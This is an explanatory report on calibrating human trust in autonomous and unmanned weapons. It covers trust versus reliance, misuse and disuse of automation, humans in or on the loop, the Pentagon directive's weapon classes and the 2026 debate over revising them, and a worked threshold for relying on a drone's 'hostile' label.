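# Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Weapons and Unmanned Systems, and How It Differs from Trust in Automated Systems

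## Trust, reliance and the operator of an unmanned weapon

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to how well the machine performs in the current conditions. Researchers have studied it for decades in aircraft cockpits, on ships' bridges and in factory control rooms, where some people relied on automatic controllers that had failed and others switched off controllers that worked. Armed forces face the same problem with uncrewed weapons, especially autonomous weapon systems, which US policy defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare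 Command* (2026).

Suppose an operator supervises four armed drones over a stretch of road. The drones fly themselves between possible targets, and recognition software labels what their cameras pick up. One drone reports a hostile truck. The operator has a few seconds to let the drone attack, check the image, or stop the attack, while the other three drones keep producing labels. If the operator stops an attack on a truck carrying a rocket crew, soldiers further down the road may die, but letting the drone attack a truck carrying a family would probably kill the family.

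*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets unaided, and software labelled the vehicles there "enemy" or "friendly". Students could accept a label outright or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, all four drones' labels were always correct; for others, one drone's labels were correct only 70 percent of the time. Shaw's team told some students how accurate each drone was and gave them feedback after every answer, while the rest had to judge the drones' accuracy for themselves.

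### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Shaw's definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. An operator would not need to trust the drone if they had time to inspect every truck themselves, or if they had nothing to lose from its mistakes.

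Lee and See deliberately call trust an attitude, to separate it from intention and behaviour. The most widely used definition, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an action. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the drone act, following its advice or leaving it unchecked. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, the effort of using the machine and the time available. An operator with four labels waiting may accept one from a drone they distrust because there is no time to look, while another may trust the drone completely and still open the image because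 the unit's rules require it.

Trustworthiness is how well the drone performs in given conditions, regardless of what anyone believes about it. It can fall without anyone noticing. If dust blows across the road, or the enemy starts covering trucks with civilian tarpaulin, software that was right 19 times in 20 in the morning might be right only 12 times in 20 by the afternoon. If nobody tells the operator, their trust in the software and reliance on it will not change.

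Trust in a machine can also change without any change in the machine. In Shaw's experiment, students who had no accuracy figures gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often, although one drone was wrong three times in ten and the others never erred. Students who had the figures rated the faulty drone lower. Their ratings matched the drones' accuracy much better, but they were hardly any better at identifying targets. The students had little at stake, which is a real weakness in a study of trust because trust by definition involves vulnerability. Soldiers under fire might behave differently, in either direction.

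Lee and See review two further findings that distinguish trust from reliance. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but in one experiment gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowing, although the alarm was as unreliable as before. In another, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more often. That result counts against assuming that trust measured with a questionnaire will predict reliance.

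### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people interact with automation. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. The term does not imply wrongdoing. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system by failing to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Designers and managers commit the fourth error, abuse, when they automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the automation. A headquarters that doubles an operator's drones from four to eight because the aircraft fly themselves may leave nobody with time to check a label. That decision comes well before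 the operator decides how far to trust the aircraft, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers overlook how rare real targets are. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles on a road are hostile, and software flags 9 of those 10 but also 5 percent of the harmless ones, it raises about 59 alerts, of which about 50 are false. An operator who dismisses every alert will be right about 85 percent of the time but will let all nine detected hostile vehicles through. Tightening the threshold reduces false alerts but increases the number of hostile vehicles missed, so where to set it depends on which error does more harm.

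*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats with automatic cues, measures misuse as the share of wrong cues a person accepts and disuse as the share of correct cues a person rejects. One person can make both errors in the same hour with the same machine. Suppose a drone labels 100 vehicles and gets 70 right, and the operator accepts 24 of the 30 wrong labels and 56 of the 70 correct ones. Misuse is then 80 percent and disuse 20 percent. The operator accepted 80 percent of the labels whether they were right or wrong, so any checking added no information. The two percentages sum to 100 whenever an operator accepts right and wrong labels at the same rate, and a check that separates good labels from bad lowers the sum.

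Over-trust and under-trust are errors of attitude, in which an operator trusts a machine more or less than its performance warrants. They often lead to misuse and disuse, but an overloaded operator may approve a wrong label despite judging the drone's reliability correctly. Accuracy figures may help an operator who trusts the software too much, but they will do little for one who has no time to act on them and needs fewer drones or a longer pause before the strike.

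### The steps to a strike, and the human in, on or out of the loop

An attack has several stages, and a machine may carry out any of them. For targets that turn up while an operation is under way, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) list five steps: find, fix, track, target and engage. The US Army adds assess. "Find" means that a sensor picks out a possible target. "Fix" means establishing where and what it is, and "track" means keeping it in view as it moves. In the "target" step, people or software choose a weapon, check whether the rules and the likely harm to bystanders permit the attack, and obtain approval. "Engage" is the strike, and "assess" means checking its effects afterwards.

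The order of these steps affects what the operator has to trust. Italy's note to NATO's own targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016) places positive identification, the confirmation that the target is what the attacker takes it to be, in the "fix" step for targets of this kind. An operator who gives approval two steps later therefore relies on an identification that has already been made. If software made it, the operator relies on the software, even though the operator still decides whether to fire. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that the software joining these steps is itself a weapon system, and that definitions built around the drone or the missile leave it out.

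A second set of terms describes the human's role. A human is "in the loop" when the machine must wait for a human decision before it continues, and "on the loop" when the machine continues by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the machine carries out the task and nobody supervises it or can step in. Michael Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, takes this distinction from Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who treat the human's role as one of three dimensions of autonomy, along with the machine's complexity and the function it performs.

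The operator in the road scene could be in the loop or on the loop. If the drone waits for approval, an operator who is distracted for ten seconds causes a missed strike. If it fires unless someone objects, the same distraction lets the strike happen. The software, the truck and the chance of error are the same, but inattention has the effect of disuse in the first case and misuse in the second. An operator on the loop must therefore decide whether to trust the drone before the label appears, since a few seconds may not be enough to form a view, look at the image and reach the stop control. An operator out of the loop has to make that judgment entirely before launch.

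Terms such as "human in the loop" also need to be tied to a specific step, such as identifying the target or authorising the strike. The human may have studied a truck for twenty minutes and identified it as a target before authorising the strike, or may only have authorised the strike by pressing a button beside the word "hostile".

### Who does the trusting

Commanders, as well as operators, place trust in an unmanned weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States, requires designs that leave room for the judgment of "commanders and operators". It places duties of care on those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as on those who operate it. A commander may never see the image of the target. The commander trusts the drone, the tests run on it, and the operator's habit of checking.

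*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes that position in a battle without autonomous weapons. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted the reports and authorised fire, which struck the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. The account does not suggest that this trust was careless, since the reports all agreed and came from elite soldiers whom Ramos knew well. Good grounds for trust make a disaster less likely but still possible, and several sources that agree may share a mistake. Ramos grants that software able to flag contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, but wants it only to inform the person making the decision.

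The wounded men had made no decision. Troops near an autonomous weapon are in the same position, because they bear the risk and usually cannot stop the weapon. Their trust still affects smaller decisions, such as whether to walk in front of it. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, give the example of a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the driverless trucks will do when they meet an obstacle. They add that a multinational force may struggle to coordinate if commanders from some allied countries are slower than others to trust such systems. The family in the truck is more vulnerable than any of these people but trusts nobody in the chain.

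Responsibility seems to change how people delegate. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though it was actually the same automatic controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants thought they were delegating to a machine. One explanation is that they saw themselves as sharing responsibility with a human partner but as wholly responsible when the partner was a machine. A pasteurisation plant is very different from a battlefield, but US policy puts the operator of a weapon in much the same position, since personnel remain responsible for how they use its AI.

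### Unmanned is not the same as independent

"Unmanned" means only that no person is aboard. A pilot may steer a remotely piloted aircraft over a satellite link while a colleague studies the video and aims the missile, and the aircraft may make no decisions. The crew of such an aircraft trust the link, the camera and the airframe, but they do not have to trust the aircraft to choose a target.

A warship with hundreds of sailors aboard can also carry a defensive gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The Department of Defense directive treats crewing and autonomy as separate matters. It covers armed platforms whether people operate them remotely or from on board, and it has a special provision for autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms. The absence of a crew is therefore a poor guide to how much an operator has to take on trust. That depends on which steps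 of the engagement the machine performs and on whether it follows set rules or chooses among courses of action, which is the difference between an automated system and an autonomous one.

### A different kind of trust, or better evidence

Most of the ideas above come from research on autopilots, alarms and pump controllers. The central question about trust in autonomous weapons is whether these ideas also apply to a machine that chooses its own actions. Such a machine may require a different kind of trust, or the ordinary kind based on better evidence.

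The main argument for the second answer comes from Lee and See. Trust between people rests largely on loyalty, goodwill and common values, but they write that automation "lacks intentionality", meaning that it has no motives of its own, only the purpose its designers gave it. If that holds for an autonomous drone, then trusting the drone means expecting it to perform, and its freedom to choose a route or a moment to attack only means that testers must try it on more roads, in worse weather and against cleverer deceptions. But Lee and See were writing in 2004 about machines that they said did not show truly autonomous behaviour. Mayer describes the systems now in development as a shift from a tool at a commander's disposal to a partner with which people must cooperate, and we usually care about a partner's reasons for acting.

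People disagree about whether better test evidence is enough to justify trusting a drone. Suppose two drones have the same test record, and both have always held fire near ambulances. One does so because avoiding protected vehicles is among the goals it weighs when it plans an attack. The other does so only because ambulances never appeared beside targets in its training images. The two may behave differently on a new road where a rocket crew is parked next to an ambulance. Those who think better evidence is enough will say that a better test would have included that road. Others reply that nobody can test every road, so an operator needs some grounds for believing that the drone holds fire for the right reason. Ramos would trust neither drone with the decision in close ground combat, arguing that machines lack the judgment it requires and that more data will not supply it.

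Experiments have not settled the matter. Konaev and colleagues found that much of the research on trust between people and machines concerns automated systems, and notably less concerns autonomous ones.

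## Automated and autonomous systems: where the line falls

People use the word "autonomous" for two different properties of a weapon. The first is the ability to work out a course of action for itself instead of following rules that somebody wrote in advance. The second is the ability to operate with little human involvement after it is switched on. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a weapon can have either alone. A ship's gun that follows fixed rules can open fire without anyone's approval, while a drone that plans its own flight might not attack until a pilot has picked the target.

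### Two definitions

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) used the first property. The Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that its task force had been looking for obstacles to wider military use of autonomy. The Board, as quoted by C4ISRNET (2016), classed systems as automated if they are governed by "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations". An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to accomplish goals, drawing on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Board also described autonomy as delegating a decision to an entity that may act "within specific boundaries", so an autonomous system still works within limits that somebody else set.

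"Compose" is the more important verb in that definition. Even a thermostat selects between on and off, but its designers listed both options in advance. A drone with ten legs to fly and three possible headings on each has 59,049 possible routes. Its designers wrote a method for scoring routes by fuel use and exposure to enemy radar, but they didn't specify which route the drone would fly. An operator who has read the whole manual will know what kind of route scores well but may not know where the drone will be in five minutes.

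The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons uses the second property. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the text that the previous section drew on dates from January 2023. In it the Department of Defense sorts weapons by whether an operator selects the target, where selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The directive has three classes:

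- An autonomous weapon system can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators intervene and terminate engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system, after activation, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups", and an operator must have selected them.

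Supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon, not a class halfway between the other two, because a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even if someone is watching and ready to stop it.

The drone over the road in the previous section could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, and a single software setting could switch it between the two. If it waits for approval to fire, it is semi-autonomous, even though its software found the truck and labelled it hostile. The department allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator still decides which targets to select. If the same drone fires unless somebody objects, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

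To select a specific target group, an operator must choose a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A type of target does not count, so an operator who sends a drone to attack any tank of a given model has left the selection to the drone.

The 2012 text referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the new text dropped the word "human", but the change is less alarming than it looks because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

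US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, corrected a news report that made this mistake. The policy did not ban autonomous weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop", and the revision added neither a ban nor the phrase. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the United States has deliberately kept vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recalls a 2016 statement in which US diplomats at the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which the weapon operates.

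The classes mainly determine who must approve a weapon. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding, on top of the usual testing and training. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised defensive systems and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The officials who wrote the definitions had to decide which programmes needed extra review, and the definitions suit that purpose fairly well.

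They fit the study of trust less well, partly because the terms are misleading. An "autonomous weapon system" need not be an "autonomous system", because the directive defines the first term and the Board defines the second.

### Six weapons under both definitions

| Weapon | How it arrives at an action (Defense Science Board) | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Automated | None, because the directive excludes mines |
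| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Automated | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Largely automated | Autonomous |
| Drone that homes on a target its pilot chose | Automated | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that plans its own way to a target its operator chose | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that finds its own target | Depends on how it searches and attacks | Autonomous |

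A pressure mine explodes when enough weight presses on it, which is about the simplest rule a weapon can follow. Read literally, the directive's definition comes close to covering such a mine, since nobody intervenes between arming and explosion. One could argue that a mine selects nothing because it identifies nothing, but this argument is weaker for naval mines that compare a passing ship's sound or magnetic field with stored patterns before they detonate. The department avoids the dispute by excluding mines from the directive, along with unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and cyber capabilities.

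The close-in gun is a warship's last defence against missiles that may be seconds away. In automatic mode, its radar picks up a track, its computer compares the track's speed, heading and range with set criteria, and the gun fires if the track meets them. The gun is automated under the Board's definition because every step follows a rule, but it is also an autonomous weapon under the directive because no operator selects the missile.

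One exemption from senior review exists because of weapons like this gun. In the Department of Defense's 2012 text, it covered supervised weapons that defended crewed platforms and installations against sudden or massed attacks, if they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits these weapons to materiel targets (equipment) but extends the exemption to networked defences and to the protection of drones and uncrewed vessels.

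Israel's Harpy, used against radars since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it dives on a target. Just Security calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's rule about target groups, because the crew chooses an area and a kind of signal rather than a particular radar. Yet its method of attack is simple. It finds an emission that matches a stored pattern and dives on the source. Someone who knows this can foresee much of what it will do, including that it may attack a matching radar next to a clinic. A weapon can therefore be autonomous under the official definition and still be fairly easy to understand.

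A drone that homes on a target its operator chose raises fewer difficulties. Operators flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Their guidance could follow the selected target even if the data link failed. These versions were semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target, and a system can follow a moving image using fixed rules.

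If that drone had a planner, its operator could select one particular bridge and the drone would work out a route, change it when a new air-defence radar appeared, wait for another drone to draw fire, and pick the angle of attack. The drone would be autonomous in almost every respect under the Board's definition. It would still be semi-autonomous under the directive because a person chose the bridge, and its planning would not make senior review necessary.

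Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, in which quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia, partly resembled this case. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own vision software, and detonate on impact. If the target groups were specific enough, these drones were semi-autonomous weapons. Even so, apart from the choice of target group, they left more to software than the Harpy does.

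After Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any link to an operator. If the reports are right, the V2U is autonomous under the directive, but they do not settle how the Board would have classified it. A drone that flies a fixed search pattern and dives on the first object its recognition software scores above a threshold is following a rule, whereas one that compares several targets, holds back because a better one may appear, and routes itself around jammers is composing a course of action.

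Machine learning blurs the Board's line between automated and autonomous systems, which works best where people can state the rules. A trained recognition network whose settings no longer change gives the same picture the same score every time, so in a sense it follows a fixed rule. But that rule came out of training data, and nobody can write it out in a form an operator could read. An operator therefore learns much less from being told that a drone with such a network is "automated" than from being told the same about a ship's gun.

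Even specialists use "autonomous" in both senses. In the CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that takes a goal and works out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack. They then describe the V2U as "fully autonomous". These statements conflict if "autonomous" has a single meaning, but are compatible if the first concerns composing courses of action and the second concerns attacking without an operator.

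### Capability and permission

Outsiders often cannot tell which class a weapon belongs to, even when they know the model. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible autonomous use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously because it attacked without a data connection to its operator. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the strikes. The two sides agree on the model but dispute how its users had set it up that day.

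Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, show the same gap. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and complete a whole mission, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, according to Just Security. By that description, the operators use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

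The directive's wording adds to the difficulty because it defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon *can* do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people *intend* it to do. A drone like the Altius may meet both definitions. The department deals with this overlap through modes of operation. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless its autonomous use is exempt, but a weapon that the department never intends to use autonomously does not. Commanders must then keep the weapon within its approved use.

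This is a reasonable way to run an approval process, but it makes the class of a weapon depend on orders and settings as well as on engineering. Knowing the model of an aircraft is therefore not enough to decide how far to trust it. If a drone has waited for an operator's approval all month and then starts a shift in autonomous mode, the operator is using a different class of weapon, even though the aircraft is the same.

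### Functions, degrees and levels

Engineers have long objected to calling any whole machine autonomous. A drone may navigate by itself but depend on a person for everything to do with targets. One that finds targets very well may still be unable to land in a crosswind. Slides from the Defense Science Board describe autonomy as "a capability (or a set of capabilities)" and list the idea that it provides independent thought among common misperceptions. A machine's actions remain limited by the capabilities that people programmed into it.

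The objection is right about machines in general, but it is weaker against the directive, because the department classified weapons by only two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Flying itself across a continent does not make a drone autonomous in the directive's sense. Approval also has to attach to something that an armed force can buy, store and issue, which is a weapon rather than a function. The objection applies more strongly to the Board's definition, which refers to what "a system" must be able to do. That definition makes better sense when applied to one function at a time, since the same system could have automated target recognition and autonomous route planning.

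A second complaint is that autonomy comes in degrees. Just Security describes a spectrum based on how much control an operator has over identifying, tracking and engaging a target. Any line across it will put similar weapons on opposite sides. Speed limits also treat similar cases differently and are still useful, and an official who must approve or refuse a weapon needs a line somewhere.

However, the definition itself still involves questions of degree. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may search for them one by one.

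The answer cannot be a plain yes, because the area the drones must search grows quickly with time. If tanks move at 30 kilometres an hour, then after two minutes each is within one kilometre of where it started, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the radius is ten kilometres and the area about 314 square kilometres. At two minutes the drones are still looking for the tanks that the commander chose, whereas at 20 they are searching for anything that looks similar in a district that may contain other vehicles, and perhaps other units' tanks. The original selection then has much less influence on what they attack, though no one can name the minute at which it stops having any.

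The same thing happens with homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. The directive sets no figure for that probability. A missile has the same official class whether it is fired at a lone warship in open sea or into a crowded strait, though the operator has to trust it far more in the strait.

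The third objection concerns scales. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which designers have adapted since. At the first level, the human does everything. At the fifth, the computer acts if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at the tenth, it acts without regard to the human. The road drone that waits for approval is at the fifth level, and the one that fires unless someone objects is at the sixth.

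Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and colleagues criticised such scales in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argue that one number cannot express autonomy because it has at least two dimensions: a machine may be able to look after itself without being free to direct itself, or the reverse. A scale also makes design look like progress towards full autonomy, with less for people to do at each step, when machines that do more usually create new work for the people around them. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) likewise urged the Pentagon to stop basing designs on levels of autonomy. It proposed that designers specify which decisions people and computers should each make at each stage of a mission and level of command. The Board's slides list some of the new work that such machines create: new forms of data overload, gaps between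 responsibility and authority, and joint activity that may need more people to coordinate it.

Defenders of levels can reasonably reply that each function of a machine should have its own level. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gave each its own level. A drone can then rate high on analysis and low on decision. This answers the complaint about a single number and shows an operator which judgments the software has already made. It does not answer the complaint about new work, because the levels still leave out how people and machines adjust to one another during a mission. They are useful for describing an existing design but are a poor guide to planning a new one.

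The directive does not rank its categories this way, so most of this criticism does not apply to it. Readers introduce a ranking themselves when they treat "semi-autonomous", "supervised" and "autonomous" as three levels and assume that a weapon at a lower level must be simpler or safer. The drone that plans its own route to a bridge shows that a lower-level weapon need not be simpler, and the definitions give no reason to think it would be safer.

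### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

These questions became urgent on 5 June 2026, when Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive, which set a deadline of 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

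The memorandum does not define autonomy, but it defines two properties that AI in national security must have, and these come close to the two meanings of the word. Steerability, "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, concerns how the machine arrives at its actions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so it concerns what people can still do about what the system does. The memorandum evidently does not treat either property as a substitute for the other.

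Bondar and Mande want the revision to cover targeting software, which they regard as a weapon system in itself. They point out that the directive's test is based on function, namely selecting and engaging targets, which this software already does or soon will. Their proposed definition would cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or in the software that commands munitions. They consider the revision urgent because of the war in Ukraine, where they estimate that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and where Ukrainian forces run some 400 types of drone through shared battlefield software.

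This argument has considerable merit, because the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a programme office could use that clause to keep targeting software out of review. But Bondar and Mande also say that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That is much wider than their own definition, and it might include software that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase. Their definition is also narrower than their argument in one respect. Most targeting software today proposes targets for a person to approve. Since a person still intervenes, such software would not be autonomous under either the old or the new wording, even if the person approves targets very quickly.

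Just Security argues for a smaller revision that would keep the three classes and add guidance on how they apply to current weapons, especially on how narrowly a specific target group must be defined. It also proposes that the scheme cover what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out tasks in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. Both proposals would have the Pentagon decide how to classify planning and targeting software, but they differ over whether that requires a new definition or a clearer explanation of the existing one.

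The smaller revision would probably help drone operators more. They gain little from learning that the headquarters software is officially a weapon system, but would gain a great deal from a rule on how long a target selection stays valid, because that rule would determine which searches the drone may carry out. Commanders, however, rely on the software that joins the sensors to the drones. If nobody reviews it as part of a weapon, they may have to judge it on much less evidence than they have for the drones.

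The definitions also matter to contractors. Just Security notes that they came up in a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Two parties can sign a clause that forbids "fully autonomous weapons" and later find that one meant machines that plan for themselves while the other meant machines that fire without approval.

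### Which test matters for trust

The Board's test matters more for deciding how far to trust a weapon. Calibrated trust depends on how well the weapon performs in current conditions, which always differ somewhat from test conditions. If the weapon follows rules that people can state, an operator can often use them to predict what it will do in a new situation. For example, the crew of a ship's gun can work out that a friendly aircraft with the wrong heading and speed will meet the criteria for an enemy missile. If a machine composes its own plans, the operator cannot predict its behavior from stated rules and has to rely on evidence of its past choices.

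The advantage of rules has limits. A weapon with 20 yes-or-no conditions has 1,048,576 possible combinations, more than any crew can remember, and some will produce results that the designers never considered. But a planner that may fly only inside a small box over open water might behave predictably. The Board's test is therefore a better guide to the kind of evidence an operator needs than to how predictable the weapon will be.

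Whether a system meets the directive's test affects what happens when trust is misplaced. Recognition software might make 40 identifications a day and get one in 20 wrong, which is two errors a day. If an operator must approve each target and catches three out of four errors, one wrong target gets through every two days. If the weapon engages without approval and nobody steps in, two get through every day. The software is equally trustworthy in both cases, and an operator who knows its error rate could trust it equally, but the second arrangement puts four times as many people or objects at risk.

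An operator who approves each target can notice that the weapon's target labels are getting worse and start checking more of them. Without this approval step, the operator has to decide before launch how far to trust the weapon. If the weapon also makes its own plans, the operator has to decide without knowing where it will go.

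## What it means for trust to be calibrated

An operator's trust in a drone can match the drone's performance in one respect but not in another, so Lee and See distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution and specificity.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal of a graph with a machine's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical axis. Over-trust lies above the diagonal, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below it.

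Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of a machine's capability. It is poor when capability varies widely but trust hardly changes. Suppose a drone labels vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear air, 80 percent in haze and 65 percent in dust, and spends equal time in each. An operator who always expects 80 percent is right on average, but their trust has no resolution. A second operator, who expects 75, 60 and 45 percent, adjusts correctly for the conditions but under-trusts the drone by 20 points in all of them. The second operator only needs to raise every estimate by 20 points, while the first has to learn how haze and dust affect the camera.

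Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the machine and a particular time. With high functional specificity, trust in each function or mode reflects what that function or mode can do. If an operator believes a drone's target labels because the drone held its course in a gale, that trust has low functional specificity, since the flight controls and the recognition software have separate track records. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment instead of reflecting only its long-term average.

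Temporal specificity includes adjusting trust after failures, but Lee and See also want trust to change when the situation changes in a way that affects the machine. This second kind of adjustment is more valuable for weapons, because an operator who waits for a failure before trusting a drone less may not learn that dust affects it until it has hit the wrong truck.

Whether a high level of trust is good or bad depends on the system's capability. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams in several scenarios. The scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score, 73.2, although only 33.4 percent of tasks succeeded. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust score, 38.2. The simulated people were software agents following rules that Kalluri wrote, so the result shows that trust can fail to match performance,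 but not how often this happens among real operators.

### When to rely on a "hostile" report

How much trust is enough depends on what the operator stands to lose. Take an operator who has no time to check a "hostile" report and must either let the drone strike or hold fire. Let p be the chance that the report is right, L_wrong the loss from striking a harmless vehicle, and L_miss the loss from leaving a hostile one alone. The expected loss from striking is (1 − p) × L_wrong, and the expected loss from holding fire is p × L_miss. Relying on the report is better only if

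(1 − p) × L_wrong < p × L_miss,

which rearranges to

p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss).

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrongful strike is as bad as a miss, 0.9 if it is nine times as bad, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. Two officers who agree on how reliable the drone is may still disagree about whether to rely on it, because they weigh the errors differently.

Strictly, p is a belief about the report, while trust is an attitude based on such beliefs. But p is the part of trust that the operator needs for this decision, and unlike a feeling of confidence, it can be correct or incorrect.

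The right answer depends on the road as well as the drone. Suppose the recognition software has 95 percent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95 percent of hostile vehicles, and 95 percent specificity, which in this statistical sense means that it correctly passes over 95 percent of harmless ones. For every 1,000 vehicles, it would produce these reports in two different places:

| Setting | Hostile vehicles | Correct "hostile" reports | Wrong "hostile" reports | Chance that a report is right |
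|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the vehicles are hostile | 500 | 475 | 25 | 0.95 |
| One vehicle in ten is hostile | 100 | 95 | 45 | 0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the operator should rely on the report in the first setting but not in the second, although the software is equally accurate in both. A report meets the threshold only where at least about 32 percent of the vehicles are hostile. An operator who knows that the software is "95 percent accurate" but not what share of the vehicles on the road are hostile cannot tell whether a report meets the threshold.

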